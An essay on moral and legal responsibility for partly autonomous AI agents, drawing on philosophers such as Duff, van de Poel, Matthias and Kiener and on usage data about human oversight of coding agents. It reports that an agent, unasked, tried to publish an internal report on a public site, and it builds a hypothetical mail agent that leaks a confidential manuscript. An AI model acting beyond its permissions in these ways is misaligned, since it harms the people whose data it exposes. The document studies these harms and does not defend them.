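# Prospective and Retrospective Responsibility for Partly Autonomous AI Agents

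## Duties before an event, answers after it, and agents that act partly alone

Responsibility for AI agents covers both who must guard against the harm they may do and who must answer for the harm they have done. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as sending messages or running code. People set the goal and the limits but leave many of the steps to the software. A harmful step may be one that nobody ordered or expected, and the usual ways of dealing with a careless person or a broken machine do not fit it well.

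A driver has a duty to guard against collisions, which includes maintaining the brakes and getting enough sleep before setting out, as well as watching the road. This is *prospective responsibility*, a duty held in advance to prevent some harm or bring about some good. If the car hits a cyclist, the cyclist, the police and perhaps a court will want to know what the driver was doing. This is *retrospective responsibility*, which means that others may properly call the driver to account for something that has happened. Many writers use the terms "forward-looking" and "backward-looking" instead.

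Prospective duties mostly come with a role, and people often split them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a doctor must prescribe the right drugs and the patient must take them correctly. The person with the duty is often the one who answers later, as a ship's captain does for a shipwreck, but a duty can also fall on someone who had no part in causing the problem. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, an article from Lund University, adds that the responsible person may be a supervisor, who must make sure the work gets done but need not do it. Such a duty presupposes the ability to make a difference. Anyone who hands work to an AI agent is in roughly the supervisor's position.

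### Four things people mean by "responsible" after a harm

To *cause* a harm is only to bring it about, as a faulty gasket causes a breakdown without being to blame for it. To be *answerable* is to be open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify, whether or not one turns out to be at fault. A driver who hits a cyclist, for example, owes the injured cyclist an account even if the cyclist swerved. To be *blameworthy* is to be someone it is fitting to blame for doing wrong without a good excuse, as when the driver was reading messages at the wheel. To be *liable* is to have a legal obligation to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty. Someone who rents a car may owe part of the repair bill under the contract, even after an accident that was someone else's fault.

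Liability of that last sort is *strict*, meaning that it requires no fault. Morality has something similar. If a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase, most people think the customer should offer to pay, and most would also say the customer is not to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this case that blameworthiness and a duty to compensate are distinct and may need different justifications.

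A person can also be answerable without being blameworthy, if they have a justification or an excuse. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Someone who gives a justification denies being at fault. For example, a driver may have hit a parked car because the only alternative was to hit a child. Someone who gives an excuse admits the fault but offers a reason not to be blamed for it. The driver's brakes may have been bad, for instance, but a garage had wrongly passed them the week before. A person is open to blame only if both replies fail.

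The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes beings that are not candidates for blame as exempt rather than excused. Small children are the standard example, since nobody can reasonably demand better of them. The same entry describes a condition that is important for software, which is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they were aware of the likely consequences, or were at least able and obliged to be aware of them. The related legal idea of *foreseeability* is whether a reasonable person could have expected this type of harm.

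### What partial autonomy is

An agent usually consists of one or more AI models and tools such as a browser, an email account or a place to run code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to work without a user's involvement, and treats this as separate from what the agent is able to do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous even though it can do very little. Another agent may have full access to a computer but still ask the user before each action.

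Graded scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the role left to the user.

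| Level | The user is | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval | Plan and run the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, take over a task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and expertise | Comment, ask for changes, pause the agent |
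| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off | Approve, refuse, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log, press the off-switch |

*Partial autonomy* is the condition of an agent that chooses its own steps within a task, permissions and checks set by people. Levels 2 to 4 fit that description best. (Usage varies. On one of the scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "partial autonomy" is the second level and means only that a system can carry out a range of automated tasks.)

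Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. The same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels, depending on when its makers have it stop and ask. If they are right, someone chooses the level before the agent acts, and can choose it carefully or carelessly. They also warn that at level 4, a bored user may approve whatever appears on the screen.

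### How closely people watch

The best figures on this come from the AI company Anthropic and mostly concern Claude Code, its agent for writing software. They cover only one company's products, and AI models did much of the classifying, but they are still far better than guesswork.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows partial autonomy in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as done. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run, and the agent made the rest. One instruction from the user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

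Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. The settings at the time had users approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Newer users let the agent run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share had passed 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) against 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though not every interruption reflects careful oversight, since in 17% of cases the user's reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

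User approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of the agent's permission requests, while rejecting 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

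The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. But we would expect a decline over a session if the testers were getting tired, and it matches the worry about level 4. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans start with the automated checker instead of the human one.

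There is less evidence outside coding. In a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible (Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer). But in a pilot that Anthropic ran with outside researchers, a Stanford laboratory found that over half of the conversations it studied involved delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

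### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties are involved with an agent. The *developer*, which EU legislators call the "provider", builds the model or the agent. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it tasks and permissions. The *user* makes the request that starts a piece of work. Feng and colleagues allow a user to be another AI agent, as when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised one.

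Several companies can share the developer's role, with one making the model and another building an agent on top of it. The model's maker may then see very little of how the agent is used. Anthropic says that it has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions, and that a person may be reviewing an agent's work without Anthropic being able to see it. This limits what a model's maker can guard against and what it can explain later.

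One company can fill all three roles. Anthropic builds Claude Code, uses it in its own offices, and employs the people who type the requests. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which no employee had asked it to do. An automated checker that Anthropic had installed blocked the attempt.

### The misdirected manuscript

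A good test case is a similar slip that nothing blocks, adapted from the "Secretary Agent" of Baum and colleagues. The leader of a university research group has an agent that manages their mail. It sorts messages, answers routine ones, arranges meetings, turns down low-priority requests and passes on whatever seems to need human attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. The leader writes to students, journalists, administrators and collaborators, who are not all allowed to see the same information.

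A correspondent outside the project asks a question about the group's work. The agent finds an unpublished manuscript that a collaborator had sent in confidence. The manuscript is relevant, so the agent forwards it, and the email cannot be recalled.

The leader is both deployer and user. If the university had bought the agent and set its permissions, the university would be the deployer and the leader only the user. The agent is at about level 4 on the five-level scale. At level 1, the leader would have seen the message before it went out, but would also have seen every other message that hour, which would leave little point in having the agent.

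| | What could have been different before | What the collaborator might ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Research leader | A written rule on confidential work; no attachments without approval; a weekly look through the sent mail; no agent on this account | Why could the agent open my manuscript? What had you told it about confidentiality? When did you last check what it was sending? |
| Developer | A pause before files go to outsiders; narrow permissions as the default; tests with confidential files; a warning to buyers | Had you seen this kind of mistake before? Why did nothing stop it? Can you reconstruct why the agent chose to send it? |
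| Agent | A look at how the manuscript had arrived; a question to the leader | Why did you send it? |

The forwarding clearly caused the leak, but almost everything else is open to dispute. The leader might offer a justification (the rules were sound and the risk was worth taking) or an excuse (the rules had a flaw that no sensible person would have spotted). The developer might reply that the leader had switched off a safeguard, or that no test could cover every inbox. The agent can generate an explanation, but it is less clear whether that counts as answering for anything. If all these replies are good, the collaborator may face what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, an alleged case in which an AI system causes harm and nobody can rightly be held responsible.

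Baum and colleagues describe a slower harm from the same inbox. The agent declines meetings, each time for a decent reason, either because the slot has gone or because the topic is minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them, and one student quietly loses their supervision. The leader would probably have approved each refusal, but would have been appalled by the pattern. To find it, somebody would need to read a whole week of the agent's *audit trail* at once. An audit trail is a lasting record of what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result.

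## Philosophical argument on whether answering for harm depends on earlier duties

Suppose the collaborator asks why a confidential manuscript went to a stranger, and the research leader replies, "Checking the agent's mail was never my job." That reply could end the matter if people answer only for harms they already had a duty to guard against, but the leader still owes an explanation if people must sometimes answer for harm without having had that duty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have written mostly about what makes someone a responsible agent and about judging people after the event. A smaller group has studied how those later judgments connect with duties held in advance.

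### Hart's four senses and Goodin's "seeing to it"

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted the uses of "responsible" into four main senses. *Role-responsibility* comes with a position or task, and is close to prospective responsibility. *Causal responsibility* is just having brought something about. *Liability-responsibility* is meeting the conditions for blame, punishment or a duty to pay. *Capacity-responsibility* is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, reason about it and act accordingly. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, argues that a similar idea is central to Hart's book on punishment, namely that people answer for their actions because they can grasp the relevant considerations and direct their own behaviour.

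In the manuscript case, these senses apply to different parties. The leader has both the role of looking after the group's confidential papers and the relevant capacity. The agent caused the leak by forwarding the manuscript. The university may be liable if it had promised the collaborator confidentiality in a contract. Hart did not claim that any one sense rests on another. According to Gardner's *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), Hart treated the links between them as contingent, dependent on how the language had developed. Anyone who thinks that answering for harm depends on an earlier duty therefore needs a further argument.

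The political philosopher Robert Goodin developed the forward-looking side by distinguishing duties from responsibilities. A duty requires a person to do or avoid a particular act, while a responsibility requires them to see to it that some state of affairs comes about and leaves the means open. Someone responsible for feeding a dog may fill the bowl or get a neighbour to do it, but may not ignore the dog and hope it gets fed. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, quote Goodin's minimum requirement that the person be satisfied that some process will bring the result about, check "from time to time" that it is still working, and change it if it is not. Goodin thought a person who never checks is irresponsible even if the dog finds food on its own.

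This describes the deployer of an agent fairly well. The leader need not read every message, but must have some reason to think that the agent keeps confidences, must check what it sends, and must change its instructions or replace it if it fails. Goodin added that people can discharge a responsibility more or less completely, whereas they either keep a duty or break it. If the agent, under serious supervision, has kept every confidence but one, the leader has mostly discharged the responsibility, but a flat rule against forwarding unpublished manuscripts cannot be partly kept.

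Philosophers disagree about how much the outcome should count. Van de Poel and Sand describe a bus company director who is responsible for passengers' safety. The director hires qualified drivers and has the vehicles inspected, but a storm or a terrorist attack injures passengers anyway. The director may still have fully discharged the responsibility, they say, because it required only the ability to secure safety in normal circumstances. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, puts more weight on results. He argues that parents are responsible for their children actually being fed, not just for trying to feed them. A careful leader could therefore tell the collaborator either "I did my part" or "I let you down, though I don't know what I should have done differently." The second sounds more natural between colleagues, though the first is perhaps fairer to someone running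 a large organisation.

### Duff's dependence thesis

The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), links prospective and retrospective responsibility. He starts from the idea that responsibility is a relation in which a person is responsible *for* something *to* somebody, within a practice where people call one another to account. Before an event, the person has certain matters to attend to because they are a parent, a teacher, a citizen or simply a human being. Afterwards, others may call them to account for how they dealt with those matters. A parent answers for a child's truancy only insofar as getting the child to school was already the parent's responsibility.

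Baum and colleagues also take from Duff's work the claim that a person's earlier duty determines what they must later answer for. Suppose the stranger reads the leaked manuscript while driving and crashes. The leader had a duty to protect the collaborator's confidence but no duty to stop strangers from reading while driving, so on Duff's thesis the leader must answer to the collaborator for the leak but not to anyone for the crash.

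Duff distinguishes having to answer for something from being liable for it. He also distinguishes the responsibilities a legal system assigns from those it assigns justly. For example, English law convicts the parents of truants even if they told the child to go to school and punished the child for staying away. Duff asks whether such a strict rule is right.

To apply the thesis to the mail agent, we should ask whether the leader was responsible for protecting confidentiality and whether their instructions and checks were good enough for that role, rather than focus on the single message. Baum and colleagues point out that anyone who delegates on this scale has given up control over each item. If the leader answered only for messages they had foreseen or controlled, they would almost never answer for anything.

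"Never my job" is then a claim about the leader's duties, which the leader does not get to settle alone. But after a harm, people can easily describe someone's role so broadly that it includes a duty to prevent that very harm. Duff's thesis protects people from unfair demands only if they and others can work out their duties without first looking at the outcome.

### Van de Poel's two routes

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, describes two ways someone can become accountable. By "accountable" he means answerable, though he ties the word more closely to wrongdoing when describing these two ways. A person may have failed to properly fulfil a forward-looking responsibility, in Goodin's sense of seeing to it that something is so. Or the person may have breached a duty and thereby caused a harm. Van de Poel requires capacity, a causal connection and wrongdoing in both cases, but the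 causal requirement is much weaker where the person had to see to an outcome.

Suppose the leader was responsible for keeping manuscripts confidential but never intended to check the sent mail, and the agent leaked a manuscript on its first morning. A weekly check would have come too late to prevent the leak. Van de Poel would still hold the leader accountable, because the leader had a duty to prevent leaks and neglected it, and a leak occurred. He does not require that the missing supervision caused the harm.

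Suppose the leader had only a specific duty to keep the agent out of a folder of manuscripts. The leader breached that duty, but the agent found the manuscript attached to an old email. The breach made no difference to the leak, so it cannot make the leader accountable for it.

One might object that the looser causal test makes people answer for harms that no supervision would have stopped. Van de Poel replies that it may be hard to establish what would have happened if the person had done their job, and that neglecting a duty to prevent something is reason enough to be held accountable when it happens. That seems right if the person only has to give an explanation, but it would be much less convincing as a reason to make the leader pay.

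The leader may ask an assistant to check the sent mail, but still has a duty to make sure the assistant does it. The same would presumably apply to an automated monitor.

An accountable person is also blameworthy unless they have a reasonable excuse. Van de Poel mentions ignorance and compulsion, both of which Aristotle had already discussed. The leader might not have known that an update had widened the agent's access to old mail, or the university might have imposed the agent on all staff with settings they could not change. If the developer sent a notice about the update and the agent filed it under low priority, it is hard to say whether the leader should have seen it, and so whether their ignorance excuses them.

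Under the wrongdoing condition, a leader who took every reasonable precaution did nothing wrong and so, by either route, is not accountable. This is awkward because the collaborator has to ask to find out whether the leader took those precautions. In their later work, van de Poel and Sand adopt a looser test, on which a reasonable suspicion that somebody had control is enough to demand an account. They give the example of a person who suddenly slaps someone in mid-conversation. The slap may turn out to have been caused by a seizure, which rules out blame, but it was still proper to ask. This test suits AI agents better, since the leader holds most of the evidence about the leader's care.

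### Duties nobody answers for, and answers nobody had a duty behind

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who studied the language of responsibility at about the same time as Hart, explained one kind of prospective responsibility in terms of later liability, rather than the reverse. On his view, saying in advance that the leader is responsible for the manuscripts often means that the leader will be open to judgment if one of them leaks.

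Feinberg held that prospective responsibility can mean having control or charge of a person, an animal or a thing without owing this to anyone in particular. He called such responsibilities *in rem* (toward a thing), as opposed to *in personam* (to a person). For example, the leader might look after the correspondence of a dead colleague who had no heirs. If the agent deletes it, the leader has failed to look after something in their charge, though that care may not have been owed to anyone in particular.

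Feinberg accepted that prospective responsibilities often provide the most important grounds for later judgments, which is close to Duff's view. But he thought that people could understand holding someone responsible for a past event without any idea of prospective responsibility, whereas they could not understand prospective responsibility without the retrospective kind. Both can be right, since Duff is concerned with what justifies demanding an answer and Feinberg with what the words mean.

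In most other cases where someone seems to have a duty without having to answer for it, they are answerable but nobody asks. The student who quietly loses supervision may never learn why, and so never complain, but the leader is still answerable. A leader who ignores an agent has no leak to explain if the agent happens to behave well, but the university could still ask about the neglect. Even in Feinberg's cases, a person may have to answer to their own conscience, a possibility Duff allows.

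Cases where someone answers without a prior duty are more troublesome for Duff's thesis. As Gardner notes, an insurer pays for storm damage although nobody did anything wrong. But the insurer had agreed to pay, so it did have an earlier responsibility. Gardner's example of one person knocking another over is harder to reconcile with the thesis. It is fitting to ask the first person "Why did you do that?" even if it turns out that somebody pushed them. Gardner thinks that human beings are apt to explain themselves because they can use reasons, and that this would remain true if we abolished trials, punishment and blame. But he also says that people sometimes have no duty to explain. Duff can therefore agree that it is always fair to ask a human being the question, and limit his thesis to when somebody *must* reply.

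Duff himself discusses someone who damages another person's property by accident, and could not reasonably have known of the risk. He argues that this person still owes an apology, because they did something they had good reason not to do. Had they suddenly realised what was about to happen, they would have discovered a reason that was there all along. Lack of foresight may rule out blame, in other words, without ruling out responsibility. (Baum and colleagues defend a related view for AI agents under the name of strict moral answerability.)

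On this view, the leader had a reason to keep the manuscript away from outsiders whatever the job description said, so "never my job" is not a complete reply. But the view also makes the thesis less informative, because nearly everyone has a reason not to leak other people's work. The earlier "duty" therefore no longer distinguishes the leader from other people, and it matters more who leaked the manuscript. Duff's distinction between answering a charge and answering for an action helps a little here. If the developer proves that a different program sent the email, they have answered the charge and have no action to answer for.

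### Two careful leaders and one leak

Two research leaders might buy the same agent, give it the same sensible rules and check its sent mail equally often, but a stranger's question reaches only one of them, and only that leader's agent leaks a manuscript. Bernard Williams introduced the term *moral luck* for cases in which people's moral standing seems to depend on things they did not control. Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds. The two leaders differ in *resultant* luck, which is luck in how things turn out. Another kind, *circumstantial* luck, concerns the situations people face. For example, a third leader who never receives anything confidential cannot get the rules on confidentiality wrong.

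| Judgment | Is it the same for both leaders? |
|---|---|
| Did they take enough care beforehand? | Yes |
| Do they deserve blame? | Yes: neither does, if the care was adequate |
| Should they now change the agent's rules? | Yes, once both have heard about the leak |
| Do they owe a collaborator an explanation, and perhaps an apology? | No, only the unlucky leader does |
| Might they have to help repair the damage? | No, only the unlucky leader might |

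The first row follows from van de Poel and Sand's point that we should judge forward-looking responsibility from a standpoint at which the event has not yet happened. From that standpoint, the two leaders look exactly alike. In real life, a leak is some evidence of carelessness, because outsiders rarely know how careful anyone was. But once we know that both leaders took the same care, the leak is no further evidence of how careful they were.

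It would also be strange if the unlucky leader felt no different from the lucky one. Williams wrote about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and whose regret differs from any bystander's. In a documentary interview that van de Poel discusses, Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer of the Twin Towers, nodded as he asked himself whether he felt guilty about their collapse. Van de Poel takes his spoken answer to mean that others would not be right to blame him. Susan Wolf defends something like this combination. She thinks that outsiders should blame equally careless people equally, but that a person whose act had terrible consequences should accept a special connection to those consequences, even without being at fault.

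The dispute gets sharper if both leaders carelessly switched off a confirmation step to save time. Those who hold that equal fault deserves equal blame will treat them alike, and some criminal-law theorists would punish people only for their choices and attempts, leaving the actual damage to civil claims. Duff disagrees, holding that someone who recklessly causes a harm is responsible, and condemned, for the harm as well as the risk. Some of this disagreement goes away if we separate how much blame a person deserves from what the blame is for, since the leaders were equally careless even though only one can be blamed for a leaked manuscript.

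Baum and colleagues add that people who supervise an agent through rules are subject to a somewhat different kind of luck. It depends less on how well the agent does on a particular day than on whether rules written under uncertainty happen to cover the cases that later arise. They argue that the leader owes an answer however the cases turn out, and that a blameless failure to anticipate something can then serve as an excuse. This is their response to the temptation to conclude that rules were inadequate because they did not cover a case.

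### Taking responsibility first and getting control afterwards

Most of these philosophers assume that people must already have some control over a matter before others can fairly make them responsible for it. Van de Poel and Sand agree about responsibilities that others assign, but argue that people can reasonably *take* responsibility for things they do not yet control. Their example is a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood but cannot fairly be held responsible for road safety, which is the council's job. If the council does nothing, she may decide to take responsibility for it herself by putting up warning signs, organising the neighbours or running for the council. To do so, she needs only a reasonable belief that she can find a workable process and become able to monitor it and intervene in it.

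The leader could do something similar. They may start with no access to the agent's full log and no way to hold outgoing attachments. Telling collaborators, "I take responsibility for whatever this agent sends," gives the leader a reason to get both, or to stop using the agent if the developer refuses. Van de Poel and Sand compare taking responsibility to making a promise, and say that nobody should promise what they cannot deliver. By that comparison, a leader who makes this commitment but never asks for the log has made a bad promise.

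Taking on more responsibility is not always better, because new responsibilities can crowd out old ones. The resident who wins a council seat must deal with much besides traffic, and a leader who tries to control everything the agent sends will end up reading every message again. Van de Poel and Sand mostly regard taking such responsibility as praiseworthy rather than required. It may become obligatory if the problem is serious or urgent, if the person has or could acquire an unusual ability to deal with it, or if the person already has a close connection to it. Those considerations would give a developer that keeps hearing about leaked manuscripts more reason to take responsibility, since it can change the agent for every customer, unlike a single research leader.

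Appointing someone to oversee an agent may not make that person morally responsible for it. A university may name an administrator as overseer without giving them the means to do the job. Van de Poel and Sand would call this at most a task responsibility, which they say becomes a moral one only if the administrator voluntarily accepts it. Acceptance creates the kind of earlier duty that Duff's thesis relies on, but only from that day on. If a manuscript had leaked the week before, the collaborator would have to ask someone else to answer for it.

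## Whether an agent's autonomy leaves nobody to answer for harm

The collaborator whose manuscript leaked may find that everyone involved has a good excuse. The research leader wrote sensible rules and checked the sent mail, the developer tested the agent with confidential files, and neither could have known that the agent would send this file to this person. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for such a harm, and that such cases will become more common as machines choose more of their own actions. Others think that the leader and the developer are both responsible, perhaps along with a dozen other people.

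### The argument from lost control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from a common view that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives based on those facts.

Ordinary machines fit this view because they come with operating manuals. Operators can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so they can control it and take over responsibility from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

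Matthias then argues that learning machines gradually take control away from both parties. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct every error, but nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, so its makers have to test it and infer the rest. A machine that goes on learning after delivery may no longer behave as it did in the tests, and it will make mistakes because it learns by trial and error. A software agent also works out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear about a fault too late to do anything.

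One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias concludes that holding people responsible for such outcomes would be unjust. He also thinks society cannot do without these machines, so the responsibility gap will keep growing until there is a moral and legal way to deal with it.

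The argument also applies to agents that do not learn while in use. Even if the mail agent runs on a fixed model, its actions depend on what arrives in the inbox, which neither the leader nor the developer can predict.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Sparrow thought such a weapon could be autonomous enough to excuse its developers and commanders but not enough to be responsible itself. If so, the risk that nobody is responsible is greatest at intermediate degrees of autonomy, because the user is responsible for harm done with a simple weapon, and a full moral agent would be responsible for the harm it does.

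### Four gaps, one of which can open before any harm

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias describes only one of several problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone to blame, because everyone has a legitimate excuse | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
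| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government office that relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability or motivation to carry it out | Managers who consider only the technical benefits of AI |

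A gap in active responsibility is a failure of prospective responsibility, so it can exist even if nothing ever goes wrong. It takes two forms. In the first, people do not realise that they have the duty. A manager may believe that users' privacy and well-being are somebody else's concern, or a research leader may assume that the developer takes care of confidentiality. In the second, people know their duty but cannot fulfil it. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may intend to obey international law but break it because they lack training or give in to pressure from superiors. Similarly, a research leader may know that confidentiality is their own duty but never have learned to read the agent's log.

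Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that culpability gaps existed before learning machines. Large companies and bureaucracies can also divide a decision among so many people that it is hard to blame any of them, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

*Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, criticises the fourfold division because closing some of these gaps would leave the original one open. Even if a welfare office explained its software perfectly, for example, there might be nobody to blame for a wrongly refused benefit. The overview defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people firmly feel somebody should bear and how much anyone can bear under the leading theories. So there can be a gap even when somebody is responsible, if they are not responsible enough. This definition better describes what worried Matthias. But a deployer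 can do most about the active gap, since training and clear roles can close it before the agent sends any messages.

### Control over the decision to deploy

Matthias requires control for responsibility, but people can have control at one time and lose it later. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The chapter concludes that the driver is responsible, because he could not control the wheel during the seizure but did control the decision to drive. It also concludes that an army officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, even though the officer had no control over where the child aimed. The research leader likewise chose to give an agent access to a mailbox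 full of confidential files.

These examples show that a later loss of control is not in itself an excuse. They are weaker evidence that the leader is to blame, because the officer clearly did something wrong at the start and the driver arguably did too, whereas using a mail agent with sensible settings may be reasonable. The chapter holds that people who knowingly take a risk may be punished if the harm occurs, but by that rule any careful driver could be punished after an unavoidable crash.

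The premise about foresight has a similar weakness. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon knows that it might kill a civilian, even without knowing when or where. Anyone who lets an agent attach files to emails can foresee that a file may go to the wrong person. Matthias considers something like this reply in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that does not guarantee against errors or settle who is responsible. But people rarely need a guarantee before they can be responsible. A surgeon who knows how often an operation goes wrong knows enough to take precautions and warn the patient.

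It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the type of harm. If the description is as broad as "something will go wrong", anyone could have foreseen it, but if it specifies the manuscript, the stranger who receives it and the day, almost nobody could have. "A leak of confidential files" seems about right. The case of the student who lost supervision because the agent kept declining meetings is less clear, because the leader may never have thought that declining a meeting could do harm. The handbook chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

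### Answering without fault

That still leaves cases in which people foresaw the type of harm and took proper care, but it happened anyway. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can be responsible in these cases too, in the sense of being answerable. He calls this *strict moral answerability* and gives two conditions that are jointly sufficient for it:

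- The person caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
- The person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Neither condition requires fault, which is why Kiener calls this kind of answerability strict. Williams's blameless lorry driver meets both conditions, because he caused the child's death and all drivers have a duty to guard against collisions. The child's parents can therefore demand an answer, and he owes them one. He could say that he did his best and failed because of something beyond his control, and he might also need to apologise. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to an answer even if they already know he drove carefully, since they may want to hear it from him.

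Strict answerability is much milder than strict liability, since people who are strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took care.

Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution to keep people safe, but a child still died, so Kiener asks what the next best thing is for him to do. At the very least, he must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would insult the parents on top of their loss. By answering them, he avoids the insult and recognises their right to ask. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

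We could agree that the driver must not walk away, but doubt that he is responsible for the death. Perhaps the accident only gave him a new duty to treat the parents with consideration, which a passer-by who saw it would also have. Kiener's best reply is his contrast between answering and giving evidence. An eyewitness only has to report what happened, whereas the driver has to explain why he acted as he did and what he did to avoid hurting anyone.

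### Shoemaker's objection and the earlier opportunity

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgment. One sign that it does is that, in hindsight, they have reason to change how they make decisions. The careful lorry driver has no such reason, so Shoemaker accepts that the driver is not answerable.

Baum and colleagues describe a further objection from Shoemaker. People are answerable for what they did only if they were able to respond to the reasons against it and had an opportunity to do so in the situation. Nobody has that opportunity if the harm is unforeseeable.

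In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener grants that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. One comes at the moment of action, such as a chance to brake. The other comes earlier, such as a chance to have the brakes checked. Drivers do both for the same reason, which is that somebody could get hurt. Taking a precaution is therefore already a way of responding to that reason, and anyone with a duty to guard against a type of harm has had the chance to respond.

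The research leader cannot stop an email that the AI agent writes and sends within seconds, but may have had weeks to write a rule about attachments or restrict the agent's access.

The reply shows that a careful leader had an opportunity, but not quite why the leader must still answer for the leak after using that opportunity well. Shoemaker could say that the leader responded to all the right reasons at the right time, so the leak does not reflect on the leader. Kiener would probably have to argue that we owe an answer to people we have harmed, regardless of what the harm reveals about us.

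### Too many people to ask

A self-driving lorry has no driver, but many people have a duty to help prevent it from hitting anyone. They include its software engineers, testers, interface designers, safety consultants and users, the company's executives and the officials who keep safety standards up to date. If it hits a pedestrian, many of them will meet both of Kiener's conditions. He therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

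In Kiener's example, Carol designed software that makes a car speed up when the road ahead is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has bought tyres that save fuel but have less grip in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that one person's responsibility does not leave less for another. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but does not remove it.

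People who contributed nothing to a harm do not have to answer for it. Suppose Carol also built a backup system with a fault that would have made the car accelerate, but Dan's settings made it accelerate first. Only Dan has to answer for the crash, because Carol's system played no part in it.

The abundance of responsibility also depends on how widely the duties extend. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system shares a duty to guard against its usual risks. If someone who tests one small component has a duty only to test that component, fewer people will have to answer for harm the system causes.

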